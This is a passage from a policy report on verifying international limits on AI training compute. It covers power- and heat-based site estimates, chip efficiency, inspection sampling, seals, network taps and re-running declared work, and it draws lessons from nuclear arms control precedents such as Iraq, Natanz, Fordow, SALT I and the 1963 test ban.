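Without readings of a site's power use, outsiders can look at the equipment that delivers the power. A substation's transformers limit how much a site can draw from the grid. At xAI's Colossus, FAS used one substation as its 150-megawatt reference, but that substation supplied 142 megawatts and an older one nearby supplied the other 8. The error was small, but FAS could make the estimate only because the utility had published a figure for comparison. FAS also warns that a substation beside a data center may serve other customers, and a developer may build one years before it needs the full capacity.

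Some data centers generate their own electricity, which removes them from the utility's records but adds turbines and fuel supplies that outsiders may be able to see. Generating electricity on site also adds heat that doesn't come from the computers. A gas turbine that converts 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns 250 megawatts of fuel to supply 100 megawatts of power, and all 250 eventually leave the site as heat. An analyst who attributed all this heat to the computers would overestimate their electricity use by a factor of 2.5. A thermal image sharp enough to separate the turbines from the cooling equipment would help avoid this mistake.

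Koopmanschap and Barten see power data mainly as a complement to images. A building that looks like a warehouse may use far more electricity than warehouses normally do. A site that generates its own power may still have recognizable cooling equipment.

### From megawatts to computing power

A verifier who knows the exact IT power still needs the compute per megawatt, which depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) shows how much that ratio can vary at a single site with one owner. It assigns the same IT power, 79 megawatts, to each of five buildings.

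| Building | Start of operation | H100e in the building | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

The three working buildings have 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts, or about 840 per megawatt. With all five, Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts, or about 2,290 per megawatt, which is nearly three times as much computing for the same power. Computing per megawatt differs tenfold between the oldest building and the newest. The last two rows are much less certain, because construction had not started on either building in May 2026 and the figures depend on future Google chips.

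Replacing old chips creates the same problem without any construction. If Google refitted Building 1 with the chips that Epoch AI expects in Building 5, Building 1's computing power would increase tenfold while its heat and electricity use stayed the same.

Google publishes the main specifications of its chips, even though it doesn't sell most of them. Huawei has also publicly described its current systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips, and SemiAnalysis has estimated that the whole system draws about 560 kilowatts. At 0.77 H100e per chip, this comes to about 530 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene imply about 1,240 H100e per megawatt for the Nvidia equipment there.

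If a verifier knows that a site uses either 910Cs or the Nvidia equipment, but not which, 100 megawatts of IT power could mean 53,000 H100e or 124,000. Under the looser site limit of about 50,000 H100e, a data center full of 910Cs would reach the limit at 94 megawatts, and one full of the Nvidia equipment would reach it at 40. A site using between 40 and 94 megawatts could therefore be legal or illegal, however accurately the verifier measured its power.

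Estimates for China show this uncertainty. Epoch AI's figures for the five Chinese sites it covers imply ratios from 190 H100e per megawatt at Alibaba's Zhangbei site to 560 at VNET's. Its November revision for Huawei's Wuhu site in effect cut the ratio there from about 490 to 270.

A domestic chip that outsiders have never tested would widen the range further. Suppose a state has announced that its chip's speed is 0.5 H100e, but analysts can only estimate that each chip and its share of the server use between 0.6 and 1.2 kilowatts. Each megawatt would then support between about 420 and 830 H100e. If the state kept the speed secret too, analysts would have to estimate it from what they knew of the state's factories, or obtain a chip and test it, which would be hard if the government kept every chip for its own data centers.

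Errors in power and in compute per megawatt combine. Suppose a verifier knows, with 80% confidence in each case, a site's IT power to within Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 and an unfamiliar chip's compute per megawatt to within a factor of 2. If the two errors are independent, the estimate of computing power is accurate to within a factor of about 2.2. Measuring IT power perfectly would reduce that factor only to 2, while identifying the chip exactly would reduce it to 1.4. Once a state makes its own chips, a verifier may therefore learn more from one sample chip than from a better thermal satellite.

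A cautious verifier could assume that every site uses the most efficient chip the state might be able to make. It would then be less likely to miss a violation, but it would suspect many lawful sites. China currently lags in chip manufacturing, so its chips are unlikely to do more work per watt than the best ones from TSMC. Nvidia's figures for work per watt are therefore a reasonable upper limit for now.

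### Look-alike sites

Heat doesn't depend on what the computers are calculating. SatVu's best-known image of a data center shows the bitcoin mine at Rockdale, whose specialized chips can't train an AI model. With an overhead of 1.4, the mine's 700 megawatts could run about 620,000 H100e of the equipment at Abilene, so heat alone would not distinguish the mine from an AI data center of that size.

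Ordinary data centers are more common look-alikes, and they also run day and night. Other steady electricity users, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, include smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospitals and universities. Ordinary images can rule out many of these, since a smelter looks little like a data center. Changes in power use over time may help rule out others. Bitcoin miners in Texas, for example, often switch off when electricity is expensive, whereas stopping a large training run leaves expensive equipment idle. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that classifying what chips are doing from measurements such as power use would probably be difficult if a state were trying to deceive the verifier.

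Even a good test produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites that could be AI data centers, of which 10 are undeclared AI sites and the rest are harmless. A test that recognizes 90% of the AI sites and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 9 undeclared sites and 99 harmless ones. Inspectors could visit all 108, but if there were 20,000 candidates and still only 10 undeclared sites, they would have to make about 2,000 visits to find the same 9.

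The number of candidate sites grows quickly as the power threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Both ranges are probably too low because they leave out some companies' private data centers and Chinese facilities. They also exclude factories and campuses that use similar amounts of power.

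### Small, shared and underground sites

As chips become more efficient, the sites that matter will be nearer the small end of this range. Five thousand H100e, the stricter of the site limits proposed so far, would need about 9 megawatts of IT power with Huawei's 910C, 4 with the equipment at Abilene, and about 1 with the chips that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028. Koopmanschap and Barten find no power signature that would distinguish the smallest clusters from ordinary buildings.

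A shared site is difficult to verify because an outside measurement of heat or electricity covers the whole site, including the ordinary computers. If a 60-megawatt data center normally varies between 60% and 80% of its capacity, its power use changes by 12 megawatts, twice what a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs. A verifier could confirm from outside that the site was busy, but would have to go in to learn how much of the work was AI.

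Underground sites are harder to see but give off just as much heat. In a year, a 6-megawatt cluster produces enough to warm more than 4 million cubic meters of rock by 20°C. The surrounding rock can't absorb that much for long, so air or water has to carry the heat to the surface. It may still be hard to recognize there, especially near other industry. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest also using seismic monitoring, which can reveal underground activity that cameras can't see. Baker and colleagues think infrared images could help find hidden data centers, particularly if inspectors can visit suspicious sites.

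Water can hide heat even better than rock. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a hypothetical underwater data center equivalent to 100,000 H100s, which would use 150 to 200 megawatts. It concludes that thermal satellites would probably miss the site in most coastal waters. Satellites have tracked warm water from a Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant had a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts and released the water at the surface.

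They still consider an underwater site less likely than one underground or in an ordinary industrial building, mainly because AI clusters need so much repair. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A state that put such a cluster on the seabed would have to keep sending maintenance ships or install a great deal of spare equipment, and satellites could see the ships much more easily than the heat.

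## Inspection and monitoring inside data centers

Inspectors inside a data center can see which chips it uses, which is the hardest thing to determine from outside. An inspector who opened a few servers would soon know whether they ran Nvidia's chips or Huawei's. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections. Only three include re-running a sample of the work an operator has declared, although this is the most direct check on what the chips did.

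### The first visit to a declared site

Inspectors could begin by comparing the building with its drawings. Baker and colleagues borrow this step from the IAEA, whose inspectors do the same at nuclear plants, sometimes during construction, to make sure that there are no hidden rooms or pipes. In a data center, inspectors would also follow the power cables and cooling pipes, because a secret hall would need both. Ideally, they would visit before the walls are finished. The roughly 25 Nvidia racks needed to match 5,000 H100s would fit in a classroom-sized room and use less than 1% of the electricity on a campus as large as Abilene.

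Inspectors next need to count and identify the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out a procedure for US export controls that would also suit a compute limit. Before the visit, the operator provides a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records, and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors then choose servers at random from the list, find them, and compare the serial numbers. It would also make sense to choose servers on the floor and look them up on the list, because a sample drawn from the list can't include servers the operator left off it.

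Serial numbers alone prove little. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes a 2024 investigation that found smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before inspections. Fortune (2026) reports an allegation that the Supermicro defendants used a hair dryer to move stickers onto dummy servers, which then fooled a US Commerce Department audit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check labels for signs of tampering, verify the identity of everyone who meets them, and confirm that the equipment works.

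Inspectors could run a standard calculation on each server they choose, timing it and measuring the electricity it uses. This would give them the chip's speed and the site's compute per megawatt without relying on the manufacturer's figures. An operator could use software to slow the chips down before the test, so inspectors would also want to examine a few of the chips in a laboratory.

### How many servers to check

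A large data center has far too many servers for inspectors to open them all. If a share *p* of the servers does not match the declaration, and inspectors check *n* of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one mismatch = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the operator has misdeclared 1% of the servers, each check has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 299 checks in a row find nothing is 0.99^299, or just under 5%, so about 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding a mismatch. The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the site unless the site is small. Inspectors need about 300 checks for either 10,000 or 100,000 servers, but only about 245 for 625 servers, which can hold 5,000 chips at eight per server.

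The table applies the formula to a site with 100,000 H100s.

| Share misdeclared | H100s misdeclared | Servers to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 |

At ten minutes per server, 299 checks would take about 50 hours, which six inspectors could do in a day. Finding a violation a tenth as large would take them about ten days. The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every misdeclared server they open. If they miss half, they need about 600 checks for the same chance of catching a 1% violation.

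### Keeping the count valid after inspectors leave

An operator could start moving chips out as soon as inspectors leave. Inspectors could seal the racks so that opening one leaves visible damage, but technicians would often have to break the seals to make repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace more than one a day, and technicians would open many other racks to fix cables, power supplies and cooling. Seals are more practical for chips that a state has agreed to switch off, because nobody has a reason to open those racks and a power meter should read zero.

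For chips in use, cameras can record who opens a rack and what they take out. The IAEA already monitors nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering. Avellar and Grunewald worry that an operator could replace the live feed with AI-generated video. They suggest using cameras that sign their images with a secret key and placing each camera in view of another. Laser scanners could monitor the same area, so that a cheater would have to fool both systems at once. The IAEA's cameras are not sold commercially, so a verifier would have to arrange a supply or adapt ordinary security cameras.

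Power meters inside the site help inspectors find equipment they missed. After allowing for losses, the electricity going into the computer halls should match the declared racks' total use. If the meters are accurate to 1%, a difference of more than about 1 megawatt would be detectable in a site with 100 megawatts of IT power. At Abilene, with 824 megawatts, 1% is about 8 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100e. Meters alone are not precise enough for the largest campuses, and they would not detect a hidden hall with its own power supply, which is one reason to check the building first.

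Inspectors would also return without warning. If they made an average of four visits a year at random times, they would have a 67% chance of arriving at least once during a 100-day training run. With an average of twelve visits a year, the chance would be 96%.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a way to check chips without a site visit. An inspector names a chip by its serial number, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to deliver it to a nearby US embassy or trade office. This works for export controls, where the main concern is whether the chip has left the country. It works less well against a state that hides chips at home, because 48 hours may be long enough to fetch one from a secret site. But it would give the verifier a domestic chip to test.

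### Checking what the chips are doing

Even a perfect count of the chips does not show what they were used for. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect an unauthorized training run. Other researchers propose using separate devices to measure the chips from outside, to avoid depending on the chips themselves.

The simplest of these devices are analog sensors, which record physical quantities such as power, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could use them to look for signs of undeclared work, such as chips using more power than the declared work needs, or declared work taking suspiciously long because the chips are also doing something else. But it is hard to know how much power the declared work should need. If a verifier could predict it only to within 10%, an operator with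 100 megawatts of IT power could hide 10 megawatts of other work, enough for about 12,400 H100e with equipment like that at Abilene.

Network taps provide more detailed evidence. A tap copies the data passing through a cable. The obvious objection is that this data includes trade secrets and customers' private messages, and Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way around it:

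1. The tap calculates a hash of the traffic, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
2. The verifier later chooses some hashes at random. The operator has to produce data that matches them, which it can't invent afterwards.
3. The data goes into a sealed room at the site, where computers repeat the work that the operator says produced it.
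4. If the results match and the work was permitted, the room releases nothing except confirmation.

The computers in the sealed room are a small trusted cluster, meaning that both sides accept its results. This is hard to arrange between rivals, since each will suspect that the other's chips contain hidden functions. Cankaya notes that researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. He therefore proposes at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. All receive the same data, and no result leaves the room unless their outputs match.

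Training takes too long for the verifier to repeat in full, so the operator saves copies of the model at intervals. The verifier picks one at random, repeats the next stretch of training with the declared data and code, and compares the result with the next saved copy. By the same sampling formula, if 1% of the stretches are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding one. But 1% of a large site's work can be a serious violation. If a site ran 100,000 H100s for 100 days, 1% of the work would be five times a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might be able to fake results it never computed, which the verifier would need further tests to catch.

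A mismatch would not always prove cheating. Computers round their results, and small differences in rounding build up when the same work runs on different hardware or in a different order. Faulty memory can also change a result. Cankaya argues that the parties would have to test the system first to learn how often innocent errors cause mismatches, then agree on how to investigate the rest.

The verifier also has to know that the chips are not sending data around the taps. Data could leak through hidden radio signals or the power lines, though Cankaya thinks filters and jamming could keep such leaks very slow. Inspectors could also fill all of a machine's memory with random data and check that it is still there, which would leave no room for a secret model. This might take tens of minutes for a group of a few hundred chips, or several hours if it included the storage drives.

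*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a much cruder approach of limiting the network connections between groups of chips. In its example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside. They could still answer questions, because text takes up little space, but they could not exchange the much larger updates needed for distributed training. A group producing 100,000 word fragments a second, at four bytes each, would need about 3 megabits per second. Google's four-region training run used links around a thousand times faster. The verifier would not have to see any code or data. However, better compression might eventually let a developer train over slower links.

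### What each method needs from the chip maker

When a state makes its own chips, the government being checked controls the company that designs them and holds the records, so a verifier can't ask a foreign chipmaker for help as it could if the state bought from Nvidia.

| Method | Needed from the chip maker | Needed at the site | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the building with its design | Nothing | Entry, preferably during construction | Standard practice at nuclear plants |
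| Counting chips | Nothing for the count itself; serial-number and sales records to trace missing chips | Entry and permission to open servers | Usable now |
| Identifying chips and testing their speed | Nothing, though performance data helps | Permission to run tests and remove samples | Uses ordinary tools; no agreed procedure yet |
| Seals and cameras | Nothing | Entry and permission to leave equipment | In use at nuclear plants |
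| Power meters and other sensors | Performance data or a sample chip, to convert power into computing | Access to the power supply | Meters exist; the conversion is unreliable |
| Unannounced return visits | Nothing | Entry at short notice | Usable now |
| Location checks by the chips | A secret key and suitable software in each chip | A network connection | Prototype on the H100 |
| Activity logs in the chips | Trustworthy security features in each chip | Occasional checks for tampering | Early versions, probably breakable |
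| Taps on links between groups of chips | Nothing | Access to cables and stored data | Pilot under construction |
| Taps on all links between individual chips | Redesigned hardware | Access to cables and stored data | Design only |
| Re-running declared work | Details of how the chip rounds numbers, or sample chips | Data, code and a trusted cluster | Small tests; pilot under construction |
| Limiting outside connections | Nothing | Access to network equipment | Design only |

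Methods that need only access to the data center would work as well on Huawei's chips as on Nvidia's. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that operators can add taps to any existing AI data center, whereas features inside a chip must be built in from the start or depend on the chip's security hardware.

If chips are made domestically, inspectors could still confirm that a site holds the chips on its list, but they would have no independent sales records to check the list against. They could build their own register by tagging every chip at the first count, so that any untagged chip they found later would need an explanation. But this register would include only chips at sites they had visited.

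Location checks depend most heavily on the manufacturer. They would be cheap for Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia is developing such a system. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers that send the signals would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. With domestic chips, the verifier would have reason to doubt the secret keys and would also need much more precise measurements. Light in a fiber travels about 100 kilometers and back in a millisecond, so timing accurate to a millisecond can show that a chip in Singapore has not moved to Beijing, but it may not distinguish a declared data center from a secret one in the next town.

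Re-running work is between these extremes. To reproduce a result exactly, the verifier has to know how the chip rounds numbers, which software version the operator used, and how the operator divided up the work. It could learn how the chip rounds from the manufacturer or by testing sample chips. Cankaya suggests that the verifier could even use untrusted chips of the same model, as long as they had no access to the operator's claimed answer. Otherwise, a chip with a hidden function could simply return that answer. The verifier could also imitate the chip in software, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000-fold.

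### What researchers have tested

Physical inspection is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as deployable now, though it requires a lot of labor and shows only what is there on the day of the inspection. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that inspectors could start immediately, while most other methods needed years of research. They think access can often make up for missing technology. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective and video inspections as moderately effective. These ratings are expert judgments based mostly on other fields, because no rival states have yet inspected each other's AI data centers.

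There is good evidence that taps work in ordinary use. Cankaya gives the example of Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic at its Frankfurt stock exchange. However, the exchange trusted its own equipment and did not expect a government to attack it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record an AI cluster's traffic in a form two rivals could both check, but the design is only schematic. Cankaya's complete system, which combines taps, sealed rooms and re-running, has not been built either.

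Researchers have made more progress on re-running a finished model to check its answers. A method called DiFR tests statistically whether the declared model produced an answer, allowing for rounding differences. Cankaya has reproduced the exact arithmetic of a model with 4 billion parameters, using unoptimized software. The leading models are far larger, and neither result shows that a verifier could check months of training at a site whose owner was trying to cheat.

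The next step is to combine these methods, and *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering company Amodo, describes a pilot the company is building that uses network taps and DiFR on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it. The team decides what to test and will publish failures as well as successes, which should make its results more useful than a company's own demonstration. Amodo gives no results for either project. Both use Nvidia hardware, so even complete success would not show how well the methods work on Huawei's chips.

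Some researchers hope to replace the sealed room with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. In one test that Cankaya cites, an Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of about 2,000 word fragments through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass itself would take well under a second. Proving 300 random samples would occupy one chip for about 67 hours, which is practical for a model of that size but would be much harder for the largest ones.

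Scale is another obstacle. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One device per rack would be much cheaper, but the errors would be larger. A site with 100,000 chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks would need about 1,400 devices.

### What a challenge inspection adds

All these methods work only at sites inspectors can enter. A challenge inspection extends that access to sites a state has not declared. Outside evidence usually leaves a verifier with a list of mostly harmless sites. In the earlier example, only 9 of the 108 sites were undeclared AI data centers. Once inside, inspectors could easily tell a paper mill or a bitcoin mine from racks of AI servers.

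Challenge inspections also still work well when a country makes its own chips, because any large AI cluster at an undeclared site is a violation, whoever made the chips and whatever their serial numbers. Inspectors there do not have to rely on a chip list that may be false, as they do at declared sites.

The threat of inspection could deter violations even if a verifier visited only some of the sites on the list. If an agreement allowed 20 challenge inspections a year and inspectors chose at random from the 108 sites, they would have an 85% chance of reaching at least one of the nine. Their chances would be better if they started with the most suspicious sites. Baker and colleagues still class these inspections as a supplement to other methods, because someone first has to suspect the right place.

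Notice of an inspection has to be short because the operator could remove the servers within hours. A cluster of 5,000 H100s might consist of 625 servers. If two workers can disconnect a server and load it onto a truck in half an hour, 40 pairs could empty the building in about eight hours. They would probably have to leave behind the heavy power cables and cooling pipes, which would be suspicious in a supposed warehouse but would not prove what had been there. The verifier would therefore want to watch the exits, by satellite or with people at the gates, from the moment it announced the visit.

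Inspectors may also find something ambiguous, such as an empty hall with far more cooling than its owner can explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could first ask for clarification, then investigate further or demand closer monitoring of that site. If doubts remained, it could call for a temporary shutdown or impose limited penalties.

### Military and intelligence data centers

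Governments have good reasons to keep inspectors out of some data centers. An intelligence agency's computers may hold intercepted messages and the names of agents, and a rival could infer the agency's capabilities just from the number of chips. A government could also hide a prohibited training run most easily at these sites, because guards and secrecy are normal there, the staff already have security clearances, and a domestic manufacturer can deliver chips without any foreign company knowing.

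Secrecy also makes a refusal to admit inspectors less informative. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a site is hiding a violation and that a guilty state would always refuse entry. If innocent commercial operators refuse 5% of the time, a refusal at a commercial site raises the probability of a violation to about 69%. If innocent military sites refuse 80% of the time, a refusal at a military site raises it to only about 12%.

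States might accept some checks more readily than others. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the risk of making them targets, so a list of military data centers may be possible. Taps and re-running would be much harder to accept, because secret data would have to enter a room containing the other side's computers. Cankaya's design is meant to prevent leaks, but even a tiny one could matter to an intelligence agency. Earlier treaties offer precedents for negotiating partial access, such as letting inspectors into a building but covering sensitive equipment.

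An agreement could also exempt some military sites from inspection but limit their electricity. Inspectors would meter the supply outside the fence and periodically check that the site had no large generators. A site limited to 10 megawatts, with an overhead of 1.4, could run about 3,800 H100e on Huawei's 910C chips or 8,900 on the equipment at Abilene. A few such sites might be tolerable under a loose limit, but ten linked together could hold at least 38,000 H100e, enough to perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days.

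## What arms control shows about finding undeclared sites

A challenge inspection can't begin until someone names a place to inspect. Arms control offers the best evidence of how verifiers have found undeclared sites, because several states have built nuclear plants in secret and others later exposed them. The three best-known cases all involve uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, slightly for reactor fuel and much further for a bomb.

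| Undeclared work | Under way from | Exposed | Who exposed it | What satellites had shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment program | Early 1980s | 1991 | A defector, then inspectors | Buildings whose purpose analysts did not recognize |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2001 | August 2002 | An exile group | A large building site, which outside analysts identified only after the tip |
| Fordow, Iran | About 2006 | September 2009 | Western governments | Tunneling with no clear purpose |

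### Iraq

Iraq hid its nuclear weapons program for most of a decade while the IAEA was inspecting the country. Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the program employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion between 1981 and 1991. The inspectors checked nuclear material at the sites Iraq had declared and had little authority to look anywhere else.

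Much of the secret work used calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with powerful magnets. *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that American analysts discounted the possibility that Iraq would choose calutrons, because the United States had used them for its first atom bombs and found them slow and inefficient. The main calutron plant, at Tarmiya, stood above ground, where satellites could photograph it. It needed a lot of electricity, but Iraq brought the power in through buried cables.

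An Iraqi engineer defected after the Gulf War ended in February 1991 and revealed the calutrons. The UN Security Council had ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear materials and facilities, but FAS lists both calutron plants and two centrifuge sites among the facilities Iraq left out. Inspectors arrived in May and confirmed the calutron plants over the summer. Davis and Kay judged that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

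American analysts failed to recognize Tarmiya as a uranium enrichment site because they were not looking for electromagnetic separation. Analysts could similarly miss a data center if a state designed the building around an unfamiliar domestic chip. Epoch AI's cooling model already fails on Amazon's buildings, even though Amazon isn't trying to hide them.

US intelligence agencies later made the opposite mistake with Iraq, concluding in 2002 that it was still running weapons programs it had suspended by 1996 (Coe and Vaynman, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, 2019). The agencies had little direct evidence, but they didn't expect to find much, because Iraq had concealed parts of its nuclear program and most of its biological one until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. A government verifying a compute limit could reason the same way. Outside estimates of Huawei's output differ so widely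 that a suspicious government could always believe several hundred thousand chips were hidden somewhere.

### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, told reporters in Washington about a secret nuclear site near Natanz. Later that year the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, found the site in commercial satellite images. It concluded that the site's large underground halls were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. IAEA officials visited the site in February 2003.

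Iran argued that building the plant broke no rule. Its arrangement with the IAEA required it to report a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. An AI agreement could leave the same gap if it required states to declare a data center only when the computers started running. If states had to declare data centers at the start of construction, an undeclared building site would be a violation a year or more earlier.

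Fordow was a smaller plant, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, in tunnels under a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in a short letter on September 21, 2009, probably because it had already learned that the site had been found. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew about the site, and US officials said they had been following it for years. Older satellite images showed tunneling there from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, but the tunnels could have had many uses.

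The date a site became public can therefore exaggerate how long it stayed hidden from governments. Western agencies knew about Fordow well before September 2009, and US intelligence may have known about Natanz before the exiles spoke publicly. At Natanz, satellite images confirmed a tip. At Fordow, nobody has published enough to show whether an image or a human source came first. Neither case is good evidence that satellites can find a hidden plant by themselves.

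Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the IAEA identifies suspect sites mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence services and has no comprehensive process of its own for finding undeclared plants. Inspectors then investigate, and their findings are more credible than those of a rival's spies. The IAEA's failure in Iraq led to the additional protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places, generally with 24 hours' notice.

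Baker reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, while weaker earlier ones repeatedly missed undeclared plants. This record is encouraging, but it rests on only a few known attempts to cheat, and nobody knows how many sites remain hidden. It also depends on governments being willing to share secret intelligence. A state with poor intelligence on China would have to trust another state to tell it where to look.

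### Missile silos and submarines

The United States and the Soviet Union made the search much easier in 1972 by limiting weapons they could already count from space. Their interim agreement on offensive arms, from the SALT I talks, froze the number of land- and submarine-based launchers for long-range missiles. A land-based launcher was usually a silo, a concrete shaft that takes months to build and can't be moved. A missile submarine takes years to build and eventually has to leave the shipyard. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into how to check an agreement without entering the other side's territory.

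A state could keep spare missiles in a warehouse, where satellites could not reliably count them, so the negotiators of the 1972 agreement limited launchers instead. An earlier American proposal, the 1964 Freeze, had failed partly because it would have required inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success mainly to better satellites. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to cap large data centers and leave stored chips uncounted. This would be riskier than limiting launchers, because a spare missile is of little use without a launcher, whereas spare chips can be installed in any building with enough power and cooling.

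Article V of the agreement, which appears in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*, also prohibited interference with national technical means, such as satellites, and deliberate concealment that would impede them. It did not require either side to change its current construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

Similar clauses in an AI agreement could forbid states from jamming satellites, hiding cooling equipment or disguising substations. Their main advantage is that a verifier could object to a cover without knowing what was under it. But every data center has a roof that hides equipment, and a state could argue that indoor substations, already common in China, are also normal. The parties would have to define what counts as normal before the agreement took effect. The clauses would also do little to help find a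 hidden cluster that looked like an ordinary factory and needed no unusual cover.

### Three inspections or seven

In the negotiations for a nuclear test ban, the two sides disagreed about how to check seismic events that their instruments could not identify. Distant sensors could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but an underground test shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and seismographs of the early 1960s could not always distinguish the two. The United States and Britain therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors.

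By April 1963 the Western countries had reduced their demand from about 20 inspections a year to seven, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three. Part of the dispute came from a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four, but Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* adds that Dean and a Soviet diplomat had spoken without an interpreter.

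The numbers did matter. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, an American negotiator recalls that Soviet scientists had claimed that their country had no more than 60 unidentified tremors a year. The table shows the chance of inspecting at least one secret test if inspectors chose at random from 60 such tremors.

| Inspections a year | One of the 60 is a test | Five of the 60 are tests |
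|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% |

Inspectors would have done better than this by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Kennedy pointed out that a tremor in a region without earthquakes would be highly suspicious. Even so, no calculation could determine whether a 47% chance of catching a series of tests was enough. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

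Khrushchev thought more than three inspections would amount to spying. Kennedy offered precautions for the inspectors' journeys and acknowledged that a tremor near a sensitive military base would be a real problem. On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections.

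Negotiators initialed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on July 25, 1963, after only ten days of talks. The treaty was easier to verify because it left both sides free to test underground. In August, the month it signed the treaty, the United States began preparing a series of larger underground tests. A compute limit could likewise be made easier to verify by covering only sites large enough to see from outside, but developers would then have a reason to split their training among smaller sites, and could do so legally.

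Remote sensing did eventually improve. Baker describes an international network of 300 sensor stations for detecting nuclear tests, including underground ones. It supports a comprehensive test ban that negotiators finished in 1996 but that has not entered into force. According to Daley, a group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing the ideas behind the network. Verifiers of an AI agreement would have much less time to develop their methods, because the sites they have to find keep getting smaller.

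### Access that reassures one side can expose the other

Khrushchev's fear of spies is an example of what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency-security trade-off. A state wants enough access to know that its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a conflict. Harack and colleagues list this trade-off among the challenges of verifying an AI agreement.

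Coe and Vaynman set out the argument in a mathematical model. One state considers arming in secret, and the other tries to detect it with satellites and spies. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, a deal without inspectors can hold if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

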